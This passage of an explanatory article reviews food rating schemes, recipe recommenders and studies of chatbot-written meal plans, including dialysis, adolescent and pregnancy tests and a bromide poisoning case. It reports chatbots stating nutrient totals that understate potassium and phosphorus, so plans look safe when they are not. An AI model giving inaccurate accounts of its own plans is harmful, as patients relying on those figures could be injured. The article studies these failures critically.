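Dietitians are also poor at estimating nutrients from photos. O'Hara and colleagues asked seven of them for quick estimates of 38 meals. With ChatGPT-4 included as an eighth rater, the ICC for agreement among the raters was 0.56 for energy, 0.67 for protein and 0.31 for carbohydrate, and it hardly changed without ChatGPT. Dietetics students in a study cited by Nakagawa and Yamamoto named 79.5% of foods correctly but, like the models, had difficulty with portions, judging only 38% to within 10% of the true weight.

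Dietitians do much better with a scale. In the ready-made meal study, they weighed each component and used official tables, and their energy estimates averaged 99.5% of the label value and differed from one another by only 5.6%. The comparison favored the dietitians, because the chatbots saw only photos. The dietitians' figures still varied by 33% for fat and 40% for sodium, since weighing food doesn't reveal how much oil or brine it has absorbed.

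The dietitians in the Japanese hospital study estimated fat well from photos alone. They had all worked in hospital nutrition for more than five years and probably knew how hospital kitchens cook. The study also reports the average of ten people's estimates, in which individual errors partly cancel, so a single dietitian would have been less accurate.

The usual alternative for consumers is a food diary, on paper or in an app. Researchers can check diaries with doubly labelled water, which uses traceable forms of hydrogen and oxygen to measure how much energy a person burns over a week or two. According to Fridolfsson and colleagues, such checks have found errors of 20 to 50% in reported energy intake. The average error was 26.5% in four studies of athletes, compared with 36% for the better models in Fridolfsson and colleagues' own photo test.

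Food diaries are inaccurate mainly because people leave out foods or misjudge portions. The diary app's nutrient table is a smaller source of error, at least for calories. In a 2020 study mentioned in Nutritional Outlook, figures from MyFitnessPal's database correlated strongly with a Belgian reference table for energy, protein, fat and carbohydrate, but less well for cholesterol and sodium.

The diary error covers everything a person ate, including food they didn't write down, while the photo error covers only the meals they photographed. Someone who forgets to write down a biscuit may also forget to photograph it, which would add to the error in the photo estimates. These percentages therefore don't show that a photo app is nearly as good as a diary.

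## Rating recipes and choosing which to recommend

To turn a list of nutrient amounts into a health rating, someone has to decide which nutrients count, how much of each is too much, and whether plenty of vegetables can make up for a lot of salt. Measurement can inform these decisions but can't settle them, so two carefully made ratings of the same soup can differ. A recipe recommender then has to balance the rating against what the user wants to eat.

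### Two kinds of rating

Nutri-Score rates individual foods by their contents per 100 g. Julia, who chairs its scientific committee, traces it in *Nutri-Score algorithm* to an earlier points system from the UK's Food Standards Agency. A food gets unfavourable points for energy, sugars, saturated fat and salt, and favourable points for protein, fibre and its share of fruit, vegetables and legumes. The score is the unfavourable total minus the favourable total, so lower is better. For most foods, 0 or less earns an A, 1 or 2 a B, 3 to 10 a C, 11 to 18 a D, and 19 or more an E.

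If a food has 11 or more unfavourable points, its protein doesn't count towards its grade unless the food is cheese. This stops protein from improving the grade of a salty, fatty product. Drinks have their own tables, as do fats, nuts and seeds.

The current version of Nutri-Score dates from 2023. *Nutri-Score 2023 update* (Merz, Temme and colleagues, 2024) describes how the committee tested possible changes on databases of branded products in four countries to find grades that better matched national dietary guidelines. The new version is stricter about sugar and salt. According to CRESS, a French research centre, it also caps the protein points for red meat because of evidence linking high red meat intake to cancer. The committee's tests show that the label sorts products roughly as nutritionists would. European cohort studies have also linked diets that rated better on earlier versions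 to less cancer and fewer early deaths, but those studies are observational.

The Healthy Eating Index (HEI) scores everything a person eats over a day or more from 0 to 100. US government scientists designed it to measure how closely diets follow the Dietary Guidelines for Americans. The 2020 version has 13 components. Nine give points for eating enough of something, such as whole fruit, greens and beans, or whole grains. The other four give points for limiting refined grains, sodium, added sugars and saturated fat.

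Most component scores depend on the amount per 1,000 kcal, so people with large and small appetites can get the same score. For example, eating 1.5 ounces of whole grains per 1,000 kcal (roughly a slice and a half of bread) earns the full 10 points, eating none earns 0, and amounts in between earn points in proportion.

Researchers have validated the HEI mainly for tracking the diets of whole populations. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a recommender around it in *An LLM-RAG Approach for Healthy Eating Index-Informed Personalized Food Recommendations*, but they caution that it may not capture one person's needs or a particular culture's eating pattern. Nutri-Score isn't meant for sports nutrition, meal replacements, special medical diets or food for children under three.

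### Grading the lentil soup

Santé publique France's *Nutri-Score Questions & Answers* (2024) calls using the label on recipes "a grey area" but gives a method for apps and magazines that do so. They should calculate the nutrients in the cooked dish, apply the table for general foods, and publish the ingredient amounts and nutrient values. Soup counts as a food, not a drink.

The energy and sodium figures below come from the earlier calculation for the soup, and the rest come from USDA's records for the same ingredients. The thresholds are from *The Nutri-Score 2023 algorithms*, a supplement to a Norwegian study of the label.

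| Component | Soup, per 100 g | Threshold | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 289 kJ (69 kcal) | First point above 335 kJ | 0 |
| Sugars | 1.0 g | First point above 3.4 g | 0 |
| Saturated fat | 0.3 g | First point above 1 g | 0 |
| Salt | 0.47 g | Second point above 0.4 g | 2 |
| Protein | 3.8 g | First point above 2.4 g | −1 |
| Fibre | 2.2 g | First point above 3 g | 0 |
| Fruit, vegetables and legumes | 54% | First point above 40% | −1 |
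| **Total** | | | **0 (grade A)** |

The salt figure is the sodium (189 mg) multiplied by 2.5. For the vegetable share, dried legumes count double under the rules, so 200 g of lentils count as 400 g. Adding the spinach and tomatoes gives 1,100 g. The oil, the salt and the 900 g of added water bring the total to 2,036 g, so the vegetable share is 54%.

The soup gets an A with a score of 0, the worst score that still earns one. Only 3% of the 529 ready meals in the Norwegian supplement got an A, while 64% got a C.

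Rating by weight gives odd results for a soup. A portion contains about 9 g of fibre, more than a third of the 25 g daily minimum in many guidelines, but it gets no fibre points because most of the soup is water. Adding another 400 g of water lowers the salt to 0.38 g per 100 g and improves the score to −1, although the pot contains the same amount of salt.

The HEI treats the salt very differently. The soup has about 2,700 mg of sodium per 1,000 kcal, and any diet with 2,000 mg or more per 1,000 kcal gets none of the 10 sodium points. Someone who ate only this soup all day would score about 60 out of 100, with full marks for vegetables, beans, plant protein and type of fat, and for avoiding refined grains, added sugar and saturated fat. They would also get nothing for fruit, whole grains or dairy, but those gaps only mean that a soup isn't a whole day's food, so software should apply the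 HEI to days of eating and not to single recipes.

### Which mistakes change the grade

The earlier section on calculating nutrients worked through several mistakes with this recipe. Some of them change the grade and others don't.

| Mistake | Effect per 100 g | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | A |
| Matching dry lentils to the boiled record | Protein 3.8 → 1.9 g | 1 | B |
| Reading a teaspoon of salt as a tablespoon | Salt 0.47 → 1.2 g | 3 | C |
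| Treating 6 g of salt as 6 g of sodium | Salt 0.47 → 1.05 g | 3 | C |
| Skipping the salt line | Salt 0.47 → 0.11 g | −2 | A |
| Using the outdated fibre figure for lentils | Fibre 2.2 → 4.7 g | −2 | A |
| Leaving out the added water | Every nutrient up 71%; vegetable share 97% | −3 | A |
| Dividing by six portions instead of four | None | 0 | A |
| Leaving out vitamin C losses | None that counts | 0 | A |

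The lentil mistake cuts the calories by 43%, but the grade falls from A to B only because the soup loses its one protein point. A user would probably not question a B for lentil soup. Natural variation in the ingredients does not change the grade. Sodium ranges from 620 to 900 mg a portion, or 0.39 to 0.56 g of salt per 100 g, which scores one or two points, and the soup gets an A with either score.

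Missing an ingredient can also make a recipe look healthier than it is. Kopitar, Bedrac and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Decomposing Compound Ingredients in Meal Plans Using Large Language Models*, asked three models to break the dishes in 15 meal plans into basic ingredients. All three often left out oils and seasonings. Leaving out the salt doesn't change this soup's grade. But if the cook really had used a tablespoon, software that skipped the salt would give the soup an A instead of a C.

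Developers should store each recipe's score as well as its letter grade. An app can then flag a dish that is one point from the next grade and recheck its largest ingredients.

### From a rating to a recommendation

The simplest way to use a rating is as a **hard limit** that excludes recipes. Software might exclude every dish graded D or E, or every dish with a red light for salt, sugar or fat under the UK's traffic-light scheme. The soup's salt is amber by weight, because red starts above 1.5 g per 100 g. But the UK scheme also gives a red light to any large portion with more than 1.8 g of salt, and a bowl of this soup has 1.9 g. An app that used only the thresholds per 100 g would fail to exclude it.

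Hard limits suit allergens because a recipe's taste cannot justify the risk of an allergic reaction. They work less well for general healthiness because they remove a dish just over the limit and keep one just under it. Several limits together may also leave no recipes.

**Weighted ranking** keeps every recipe but gives each a combined score, such as w × health + (1 − w) × liking. The software predicts liking from the user's past choices, and the developer chooses the weight w. Here is an invented example, with both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

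| Dish | Liking | Health | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil soup | 0.60 | 0.90 | **0.75** | 0.66 |
| Chickpea curry | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Lasagne | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | **0.80** |

Changing the weight w completely reverses the order, although the nutrient data and the user's tastes stay the same. An app that advertises "healthy picks for you" may use either weight, and the user can't tell which.

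A developer can avoid choosing a weight by using multi-objective ranking, which drops only the dishes that another dish beats on both measures. All three dishes above would stay on the list. A pizza with 0.85 for liking and 0.30 for health would be dropped, because the lasagne is better on both measures. The user then picks from the remaining dishes. This is fairer to people with different priorities, but the list can be long.

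**Constrained optimisation** chooses a combination of dishes. Suppose a user has had breakfast and has 1,200 kcal and 1,400 mg of sodium left for the day, and still needs at least 12 g of fibre. The choices are the lentil soup, which the user rates 6 out of 10, and an invented chicken pasta with 600 kcal, 500 mg of sodium and 4 g of fibre, which the user rates 9. If x is the number of portions of soup and y the number of portions of pasta, the problem is:

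Maximise 6x + 9y, subject to:

- 277x + 600y ≤ 1,200 (energy, kcal)
- 758x + 500y ≤ 1,400 (sodium, mg)
- 8.9x + 4y ≥ 12 (fibre, g)
- x and y between 0 and 2

This is a linear programme, because every line is a sum of amounts multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software solves it almost instantly and returns 0.76 portions of soup and 1.65 of pasta. If the user wants whole portions, only one portion of each meets every condition. That provides 877 kcal, more than 300 kcal less than the user had left. Real planners avoid such gaps by choosing from thousands of dishes, but strict limits on a short list often produce menus that miss a target.

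Optimisation also makes errors in the data more harmful, because an optimiser picks dishes that look unusually good, and dishes with salt or fat missing from their data often do. If the software has skipped the salt, it records 177 mg of sodium in a portion of soup instead of 758 mg. The best whole-portion plan then becomes two portions of soup and one of pasta, which appears to contain 854 mg of sodium but actually contains 2,016 mg, 44% over the limit.

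### Three recent systems, step by step

**The HEI recommender.** The system that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026 combines the index with retrieval. It works as follows:

1. It calculates the user's current HEI. In the tests, the diets came from NHANES, a US government survey in which people recall everything they ate in the previous 24 hours, once or twice.
2. It turns each food in a USDA table into a short text that lists its food groups, such as cups of fruit or ounces of whole grains, and converts the text to an embedding.
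3. It makes an embedding of the user's health and diet profile and fetches the foods whose embeddings are most similar, avoiding near-duplicates.
4. For each of these foods, it recalculates the HEI as if the user had added it or swapped it in. The difference is ΔH.
5. It ranks the foods by αΔH + βC, where C is how well the food fits the user's profile and α and β are weights.
6. It passes the best foods to an OpenAI model, which may recommend only foods on that list and explains how each would help.

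Choosing foods by similarity in step 3 is odd, because the profile of someone who eats a lot of salt could well resemble salty foods. Step 4 filters out poor choices but can't add a good food that step 3 missed.

Wang and colleagues tested the system by simulation on 2,416 survey respondents they had not used to develop it, although the paper's introduction and conclusion cite all 12,076 respondents. The average HEI rose by 6.45 points, with a standard deviation of 4.02, and the share of people scoring above 50 rose from 45.1% to 61.3%. The 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles each rose by 6.4 to 6.6 points.

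*NutriSteppe-AI* (Salkhanova, Nabigazinova and colleagues, 2025) describes a menu planner from Kazakhstan that uses a language model only for conversation. In the paper's example, a 45-year-old man who weighs 92 kg and is 178 cm tall wants to lose weight and asks for a cheap one-day menu without fish. The model turns this into a structured request. Ordinary code then estimates the energy his body uses at rest (1,919 kcal), multiplies it by 1.55 for moderate activity (2,975 kcal) and subtracts about 500 kcal for weight loss to get a target of about 2,470 kcal.

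A linear programme then chooses dishes from a database of 6,916, minimising the distance from the energy target, the shortfall on a health index and the cost. The menu must also have at least 25 g of fibre, no more than 2,000 mg of sodium, and no more than 10% of its energy from saturated fat. Each dish must suit its meal, so soup can't appear at breakfast, and the planner limits repeats. The language model then explains the menu using only the numbers the code has calculated.

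The health index runs from 0.5 to 5. It resembles Australia's Health Star Rating but adds a penalty for ultra-processed foods as defined by NOVA, which sorts foods into four groups by degree of industrial processing. The penalty lowered the scores of these foods by 0.73 on average.

In a test on 10,000 simulated users, the planner met every constraint for 96.8% of them, and no menu contained an excluded allergen. The median index was 4.3, compared with 3.6 for menus assembled at random. The menus differed from the targets by an average of 11.6% for energy, 18.9% for protein, 16.3% for fat and 20.9% for carbohydrate.

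The paper describes these errors as acceptable, but 11.6% of the man's 2,470 kcal is about 290 kcal, more than half of his planned deficit. The confidence interval for the energy error, 9.35 to 13.84%, is also far too wide for 10,000 menus. With the reported standard deviation, an interval that wide would correspond to a sample of about 100.

**Nutri-ATLAS**, by Kallakuri and colleagues, uses a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. It links foods to 626 nutrients, 82,238 recipes and 238 tags for cuisine or type of meal. If a user who had oatmeal and an apple for breakfast asks what to have for lunch, the system first looks up the nutrients in that breakfast. A language model then identifies what is lacking, perhaps protein, and sets targets. The software finds foods that fit the targets, looks for similar alternatives and searches for recipes that contain them.

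The software excludes recipes that conflict with the user's allergies or medical restrictions. Tastes affect only the order of the remaining recipes, based on how often the user has accepted each food when offered it. If no recipe meets every condition, the software relaxes the nutrient targets first, then the required overlap with the recommended foods, and finally the user's dislikes, but never the dietary restrictions.

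Kallakuri and colleagues tested their system mainly on 2,269 questions from a public benchmark, each with a list of correct recipes. It reached a mean average precision of 78.8%, compared with 62.7% for the benchmark's original method. In a separate check on five patient profiles, every recommended meal met the carbohydrate target and avoided the patient's allergens. The researchers make no claim about salt or sugar because their recipe data don't include either.

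One of the five meals, chosen for a 77-year-old with diabetes, was "Stuffed Hamburger-Cabbage Buns", listed at 5 g of carbohydrate a serving. An ordinary hamburger bun has more than 20 g. If these buns are bread, the recipe's data are wrong, and the check would not have detected the error because it used the same data as the recommendation.

Some chatbots judge whether a recipe is suitable without scoring it. *Investigating the Ability of Large Language Models to Analyze Recipes for Diabetes* (Venkataramanan, Luthra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 7,607 recipes. About half came from medical websites for people with diabetes, and the rest were supposed to be unsuitable. Without guidelines, Llama 3.1 70B approved 40% of the suitable recipes. With dietary guidelines and examples in the prompt, it approved 79%, and 91% of the recipes it approved were in the suitable group.

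These models are now old, and the test has flaws. The researchers found the unsuitable recipes by searching for words such as "baked", which would also catch baked fish. Some rows in the results can't be right. For example, Mistral 7B is listed with 79% accuracy but 54% precision and 53% recall, which is impossible when the two groups are the same size.

### Did anyone eat better?

| System | Tested on | Main result | What the result measures |
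|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2,416 survey respondents | HEI up 6.45 points | How much the score rises if everyone follows the advice |
| Salkhanova and colleagues | 10,000 simulated users | 96.8% of menus met every constraint | Whether the planner obeyed its own rules |
| Kallakuri and colleagues | 2,269 benchmark questions | Mean average precision 78.8% | Whether it found the recipes that the benchmark counts as correct |

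These tests are useful for finding bugs, and a planner that failed them would not be worth trying on people. But nobody ate the recommended food, so a good result is only weak evidence about health. In the HEI study, a gain was almost certain because the software chose foods to raise the HEI, which was also what the researchers measured.

A gain of 6.45 points is not hard to achieve on paper. Someone who eats 2,000 kcal a day and no whole grains would gain 6.7 points by swapping two slices of white bread for wholemeal, which would give them 1 ounce of whole grains per 1,000 kcal. Wang and colleagues compared the recommender only with people's existing diets, so the study can't show what the embeddings and the language model add. A fair test would compare it with a fixed tip such as "swap your bread and add a piece of fruit".

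The same paper says that cohort studies link even moderate differences in HEI to differences in the risk of heart and metabolic disease, but judging by its title, the source it cites seems to be a review of intervention studies. Even if cohort studies do show this, people who already eat better differ in many other ways from people who start following an app.

Trials have found smaller gains than the simulation. In the Food4Me trial, Celis-Morales and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned about 1,600 adults in seven European countries to personalised advice over the internet or to standard healthy-eating advice. After six months, the HEI was 1.3 points higher with personalised advice than with standard advice (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.3), about a fifth of the simulated gain. Advice that also used blood tests and genes worked no better than advice based on diet alone. The comparison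 with the simulation isn't exact, because the control group in Food4Me also received advice and participants reported their own diets.

In 2024, Bermingham and colleagues reported an 18-week trial of a programme from the company ZOE, whose app gives each food a personal score. The trial included 347 US adults. Triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, fell by 0.13 mmol/L more in the app group than in a group that received standard dietary advice. LDL cholesterol did not differ significantly between the groups. ZOE paid for the trial. Its programme was also more intensive than the standard advice, so the scores may not explain all of the difference in triglycerides.

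Neither trial tested a language model that recommends recipes. Wang et al. and Salkhanova et al. both say their systems still need randomised trials. Until those trials are done, a 6-point gain in a simulation is best read as an upper limit for people who follow every suggestion.

### The case for and against ratings

The best argument for a rating is consistency. Nutri-Score always gives the same grade to the same figures, while a chatbot's opinion of a recipe can change with the wording of the question. Anyone can also recalculate the grade, as in the table of mistakes above, where the soup's B comes from a single lost protein point. Ratings are especially good for comparing similar dishes. An app that moves a user from a lasagne graded D to one graded B has probably improved the meal, even if neither grade is exactly right.

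The main argument against single-number scores is that good points can cancel out bad ones. For example, a thick vegetable stew with 1.2 g of salt per 100 g, more than 80% vegetables and a little protein gets five points for salt but loses five for vegetables and one for protein. Its score is −1, which is a grade of A. A 400 g portion contains 4.8 g of salt, nearly all of the World Health Organization's daily limit of 5 g for adults.

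Nutri-Score leaves out iron, vitamins and the degree of processing, and the HEI has no component for iron either. Nutri-Score grades also don't always match dietary advice. In the Norwegian supplement, 12 of 29 white rice products got an A, although guidelines generally favour whole grains. Once recommendations depend on a rating, recipe writers have a reason to adjust their recipes to reach the threshold, for instance by adding water to a soup.

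These faults are at least visible because the formulas are public, whereas the formula for NuVal was secret. Researchers at the Yale-Griffin Prevention Research Center in the United States developed NuVal in 2008 as the Overall Nutritional Quality Index. It combined about 30 nutrition factors into a score from 1 to 100, and more than 1,600 US grocery stores printed the scores on shelf tags next to the price.

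Many scores looked sensible, such as 100 for spinach and 1 for fizzy drinks, but others were puzzling. Pasta scored 50 and tinned peas 49, and some processed foods scored higher than tinned fruit and vegetables. There may have been good reasons, but the company never published how much weight it gave each nutrient, so outsiders could not tell whether a score was reasonable, a mistake or a favour to a manufacturer. It withdrew the scores in 2017 amid accusations of conflicts of interest and criticism of its secrecy.

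The NutriSteppe-AI paper describes its health index once with six favourable and four unfavourable factors, and once with three favourable and five unfavourable. It doesn't list the weights, so nobody outside the team could recalculate a menu's score of 4.3. A developer who shows users a health score should publish the factors, weights, cut-offs and version number, along with the nutrient figures for each recipe.

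## Checking a recommendation against the person who will eat it

The lentil soup gets an A from Nutri-Score, but it would be a bad dinner for some people. By USDA's figures, a portion contains about 950 mg of potassium, roughly a third of the daily limit for many people on dialysis. Failing kidneys don't remove excess potassium as healthy ones do, so it builds up in the blood, where it can disturb the heartbeat. Nutri-Score doesn't count potassium, so the soup's grade doesn't reflect this risk.

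Other conditions cause trouble with other parts of the same bowl.

| Eater | What matters in a portion of the soup |
|---|---|
| Someone allergic to lentils | Any lentils at all |
| Someone taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots | About 360 µg of vitamin K, three to four times an adult's usual daily target; a sudden rise weakens the drug |
| Someone who injects insulin at meals | About 29 g of carbohydrate, not counting fibre; an insulin dose meant for a large plate of pasta could cause dangerously low blood sugar |
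| A pregnant woman | The soup itself is fine, but a topping of soft raw-milk cheese could carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage |
| A growing 15-year-old boy | 277 kcal, only about a tenth of his daily need |
| Someone with an eating disorder | The calorie figure itself, which can encourage further restriction |

### Arithmetic errors and suitability errors

A plan has an arithmetic error if, for example, it states 2,700 mg of potassium when the listed foods contain 3,400 mg. Anyone with a food composition database can find this mistake without knowing who will eat the food. A plan has a suitability error if it is wrong for the person who will eat it, even if every number is right. Finding that error requires information about the person, which nutrient tables don't contain.

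The Oman Observer's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, describes a 39-year-old man who asked a chatbot called Tomo to help him lose weight. It recommended a ketogenic diet. Only several weeks later did he remember that he had kidney stones and was under medical advice to eat less animal protein. Checking the chatbot's calorie and protein figures might not have caught the problem, because they could all have been correct.

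A model can also give correct dietary advice and then suggest meals that contradict it. When someone asked ChatGPT about diet and dialysis, it correctly recommended less potassium and phosphorus and a visit to a kidney dietitian, according to Inverse. Its week-long menu then included spinach and avocado, both rich in potassium, with no warning. A developer who tests a chatbot only with questions about nutrition would miss this error.

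### Weight-loss plans for teenagers

In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (2026), Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal asked five free chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude, Bing Chat and Perplexity) for three-day weight-loss plans. The plans were for four invented 15-year-olds, a boy and a girl who were overweight and a boy and a girl who were obese. Each prompt gave the teenager's age, sex, height and weight but no calorie target, and asked for portions in grams or millilitres and foods that are easy to find in Turkey.

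A dietitian who specialises in children and adolescents wrote a one-day reference menu for each teenager. The team then used the same software to calculate the nutrients in every menu, so the comparison is based on the food in the plans, not the chatbots' own calculations.

| | Average shortfall in the AI plans, per day | Share of energy in AI plans | Share of energy in dietitian's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
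| Energy | 695 kcal | | |
| Carbohydrate | 114.6 g | 32–36% | 44–46% |
| Protein | 19.9 g | 22–24% | 18–20% |
| Fat | 15.8 g | 42–45% | 36–37% |

Carbohydrate accounts for about two thirds of the missing energy. The AI plans had less protein in grams than the dietitian's menu, and protein made up a larger share of them only because the plans were so small. The paper's discussion section wrongly describes this shortfall as an increase. The energy gap also varied widely, with limits of agreement from 82 kcal above the dietitian's menu to 1,473 kcal below it.

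Part of that gap reflects a disagreement about whether the two overweight teenagers should lose weight. The dietitian did not cut their calories and planned for them to hold their weight while they grew. The chatbots gave them the weight-loss plans they had asked for. A 500 kcal cut, common in adult diets, would explain 500 kcal of the difference in those two cases. The error there is mostly one of suitability, and a chatbot that added up its calories perfectly would still have made it.

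The size of the shortfall also depends on one dietitian's menus, and two competent dietitians could set different targets with the same formula. For the 89 kg boy, the formula gives about 2,900 kcal a day after the 500 kcal cut if the dietitian used his actual weight, and about 2,100 with an average weight for his height, roughly 58 kg. The paper does not make clear which weight the dietitian used for the obese teenagers, and the difference between the two results is larger than the average shortfall.

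The sample is also smaller than the 60 three-day plans reported in the abstract, because four teenagers, five chatbots and three days make 60 daily menus, or 20 three-day plans. Menus from one chatbot for the same teenager resemble each other, so the reported confidence interval of 595 to 796 kcal is probably too narrow.

The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, leaving out calorie targets and technical terms to sound like a teenager, but few 15-year-olds would specify two snacks and portions in millilitres. Rebecca Raeside, a public health researcher quoted in Science News Explores' *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice*, made this objection and added that the young people she works with often combine AI answers with other information. Nobody ate the food, so the study can't show how many teenagers would follow such a plan, or for how long.

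Even allowing generously for all this, the direction of the result is believable. Akduman and Cebeci (2026), in *Guideline-based evaluation of AI-generated vs dietitian-designed meal plans in cardiovascular disease*, found the same shift away from carbohydrate with different patients. They asked the March 2024 version of GPT-4 for one-day menus for 33 invented adults with heart disease. All 33 menus had less than 45% of their energy from carbohydrate and more than 35% from fat, outside the recommended ranges. Saturated fat supplied 12.4% of energy, compared with 9.5% in the dietitians' menus, although every patient had high cholesterol.

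Energy was only about 92 kcal below the estimated requirement in that study, where the prompt asked for a healthy plan without mentioning weight loss. So the low-carbohydrate pattern seems to appear with or without a request to lose weight, while the large calorie cut may depend on the request. Bilen's team suspects that the pattern arises because low-carbohydrate diets are so common online.

Averages are a poor safety test because individual menus can be far from the average. In menus for patients with high blood pressure, median sodium was similar, at 2,337 mg in the AI menus and 2,256 mg in the dietitians'. But the AI menus ranged from 1,501 to 5,954 mg, compared with 2,139 to 2,495 mg for the dietitians' menus.

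### Meal plans for people on dialysis

Dialysis patients must limit potassium, phosphorus, sodium and fluid while getting enough protein and energy to avoid losing muscle. In *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning*, Shi, Hamdan and colleagues (2026) used US national statistics to create 50 realistic patient profiles. Between February and April 2025, they gave four chatbots each patient's details, along with exact daily targets, a food budget and any allergies, and asked for a one-day meal plan with its nutrient totals.

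The researchers then looked up the foods in government databases to check the stated totals, and compared those totals with the patient's targets. They accepted anything within 10%, and for upper limits they also accepted any lower figure.

| Nutrient | ChatGPT o3-mini: totals within 10% of database | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 | Plans whose stated total met the target, lowest to highest chatbot |
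|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 42% | 38% | 28% | 12% | 24–80% |
| Protein | 52% | 34% | 50% | 28% | 56–86% |
| Fibre | 28% | 24% | 32% | 26% | 28–50% |
| Calcium | 9% | 8% | 10% | 36% | 98–100% |
| Phosphorus | 24% | 12% | 12% | 6% | 70–96% |
| Potassium | 40% | 10% | 8% | 20% | 76–100% |
| Sodium | 18% | 16% | 24% | 8% | 98–100% |

The potassium row is the most alarming. Every Gemini plan met the patient's potassium limit according to Gemini's own totals, but only 8% of those totals were close to the true values. On average, all four chatbots understated both potassium and phosphorus, which can make a dangerous plan look safe.

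The paper's example patient is limited to 2,900 mg of potassium and 850 mg of phosphorus a day. Suppose a chatbot gives him a plan that lists 2,700 mg and 800 mg. If each listed figure is too low by a fraction u of the real amount, the real amount is the listed figure divided by (1 − u).

| The plan understates by | Real potassium (limit 2,900 mg) | Real phosphorus (limit 850 mg) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 mg, 3% over | 889 mg, 5% over |
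| 20% | 3,375 mg, 16% over | 1,000 mg, 18% over |
| 37% | 4,272 mg, 47% over | 1,266 mg, 49% over |

The last row uses the average gap of 36.8% that Shi and colleagues found across calcium, phosphorus, potassium and sodium. That average includes errors in both directions, so it is only a rough guide to the error for potassium. To stay under 2,900 mg with an error that large, the patient would have to choose plans with a stated total of about 1,830 mg or less. One day above the limit may do little harm, but most patients have dialysis only three times a week, so a daily excess builds up between sessions. The danger depends on how much kidney function the patient has left.

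The energy row shows that three of the chatbots often missed a calorie or protein target they had just been given, usually by falling short. Gemini's stated calories were within 10% of the target in only 24% of its plans. Plans that fall short would give too little food to patients already at risk of wasting.

Some of the 10% failures may come from the checking. Three reviewers, none of them a dietitian, matched the foods by name, and some were hard to match, such as a "Chinese bun" with no ingredients listed. Phosphorus is also hard to check because US labels don't have to list it. The plans averaged 1 usability error when the patient wanted a particular cuisine, compared with 0.48 otherwise. All four models are now old, and the researchers allowed no follow-up questions.

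### What has improved since

Liu, Tao and Tu (2026), in *Auditing Nutritional and Behavioral Risk in Large Language Model–Generated Dietary Recommendations*, tested GPT-5 on a much larger scale. They combined 11 types of user, 7 dietary goals and 4 tones of reply into 308 scenarios and ran each one eight times, which gave 2,464 three-day plans. Software compared the energy and macronutrient totals that GPT-5 gave with guideline thresholds for that type of user. It also searched for risky phrases such as "cheat day" and "detox". The combined score, from 0 to 1, weighted nutrition at 0.6 and wording at 0.4.

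GPT-5 did very well by that score, with a median risk of 0, a mean of 0.008 and a worst-scenario risk of 0.117. The tone of reply made no difference. Among the types of user, people with type 2 diabetes had the highest average risk, at 0.033.

The pregnancy results are less reassuring than the mean risk of 0.008. Among GPT-5's plans for women in the second trimester, 26.3% (about 59 of 224) had a declared total below the audit's floor of 2,200 kcal a day. For the other four models, gpt-4o-mini and three open-weight Qwen models, the share was 54.0 to 83.5%. Because the test paired every user with every goal, some of these women were asking to lose weight, and a careful dietitian would question that request before writing a menu. The floor is somewhat high for a small, inactive woman, who might need about 2,140 kcal by US guidelines, so not all of those plans were harmful.

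To address this in cancer care, *Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses* (Ruíz Núñez, 2026) proposes that evaluators record serious safety problems as vetoes and keep them out of any average, so that clear writing can't make up for a dangerous instruction. The framework still needs testing, but allergen exclusions already follow the same principle.

The GPT-5 audit also relied on the figures the model declared. In a small check against USDA data, GPT-5's stated energy was within 10% of the energy in the listed foods in 13 of 23 plans. gpt-4o-mini overstated energy by a median of 21% and Qwen3-32B by 42%. A pregnant woman following a Qwen plan labeled 2,200 kcal might therefore get about 1,550 kcal, and the plan would have passed the audit. The audit did not check vitamins or minerals, so it can't show whether the pregnancy plans had enough iron or folate.

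In *Large Language Models for Nutritional Counseling*, Hruška, Jílková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2025 and 2026 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Le Chat and Llama. They asked each version for advice on four patient cases they had written, one each for obesity, osteoporosis, inflammatory bowel disease and endometriosis. Ten experts scored all 40 replies from 1 to 5 on accuracy, safety, personalisation and other qualities. Most of the models improved between versions, ChatGPT and DeepSeek the most. ChatGPT and Gemini scored highest and Llama lowest.

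The newer models show more knowledge of nutrition, but personalisation was still poor and remained the weakest quality. All the models tended to suggest Western food regardless of who was asking. The experts judged the text and did not recalculate the menus. Their scores were very consistent when averaged over ten experts, but individual experts agreed only fairly to moderately with one another. This is a reason to distrust any test with a single judge, including the adolescent study, which used one dietitian.

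### Documented injuries and near misses

The clearest case of physical harm involves salt. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and the hospital held him involuntarily after he tried to escape. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks.

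The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he used sodium bromide he had bought online. He told his doctors that he had consulted ChatGPT and read there that bromide can replace chloride.

The doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know what he asked, which version of ChatGPT he used (probably 3.5 or 4.0), or whether the reply contained a warning. They suspect that the swap he read about was meant for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man was also already experimenting on himself by distilling his own water and keeping to a very restrictive diet, and he lacked vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. He was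 certainly poisoned, but the chatbot's contribution is plausible and unproven.

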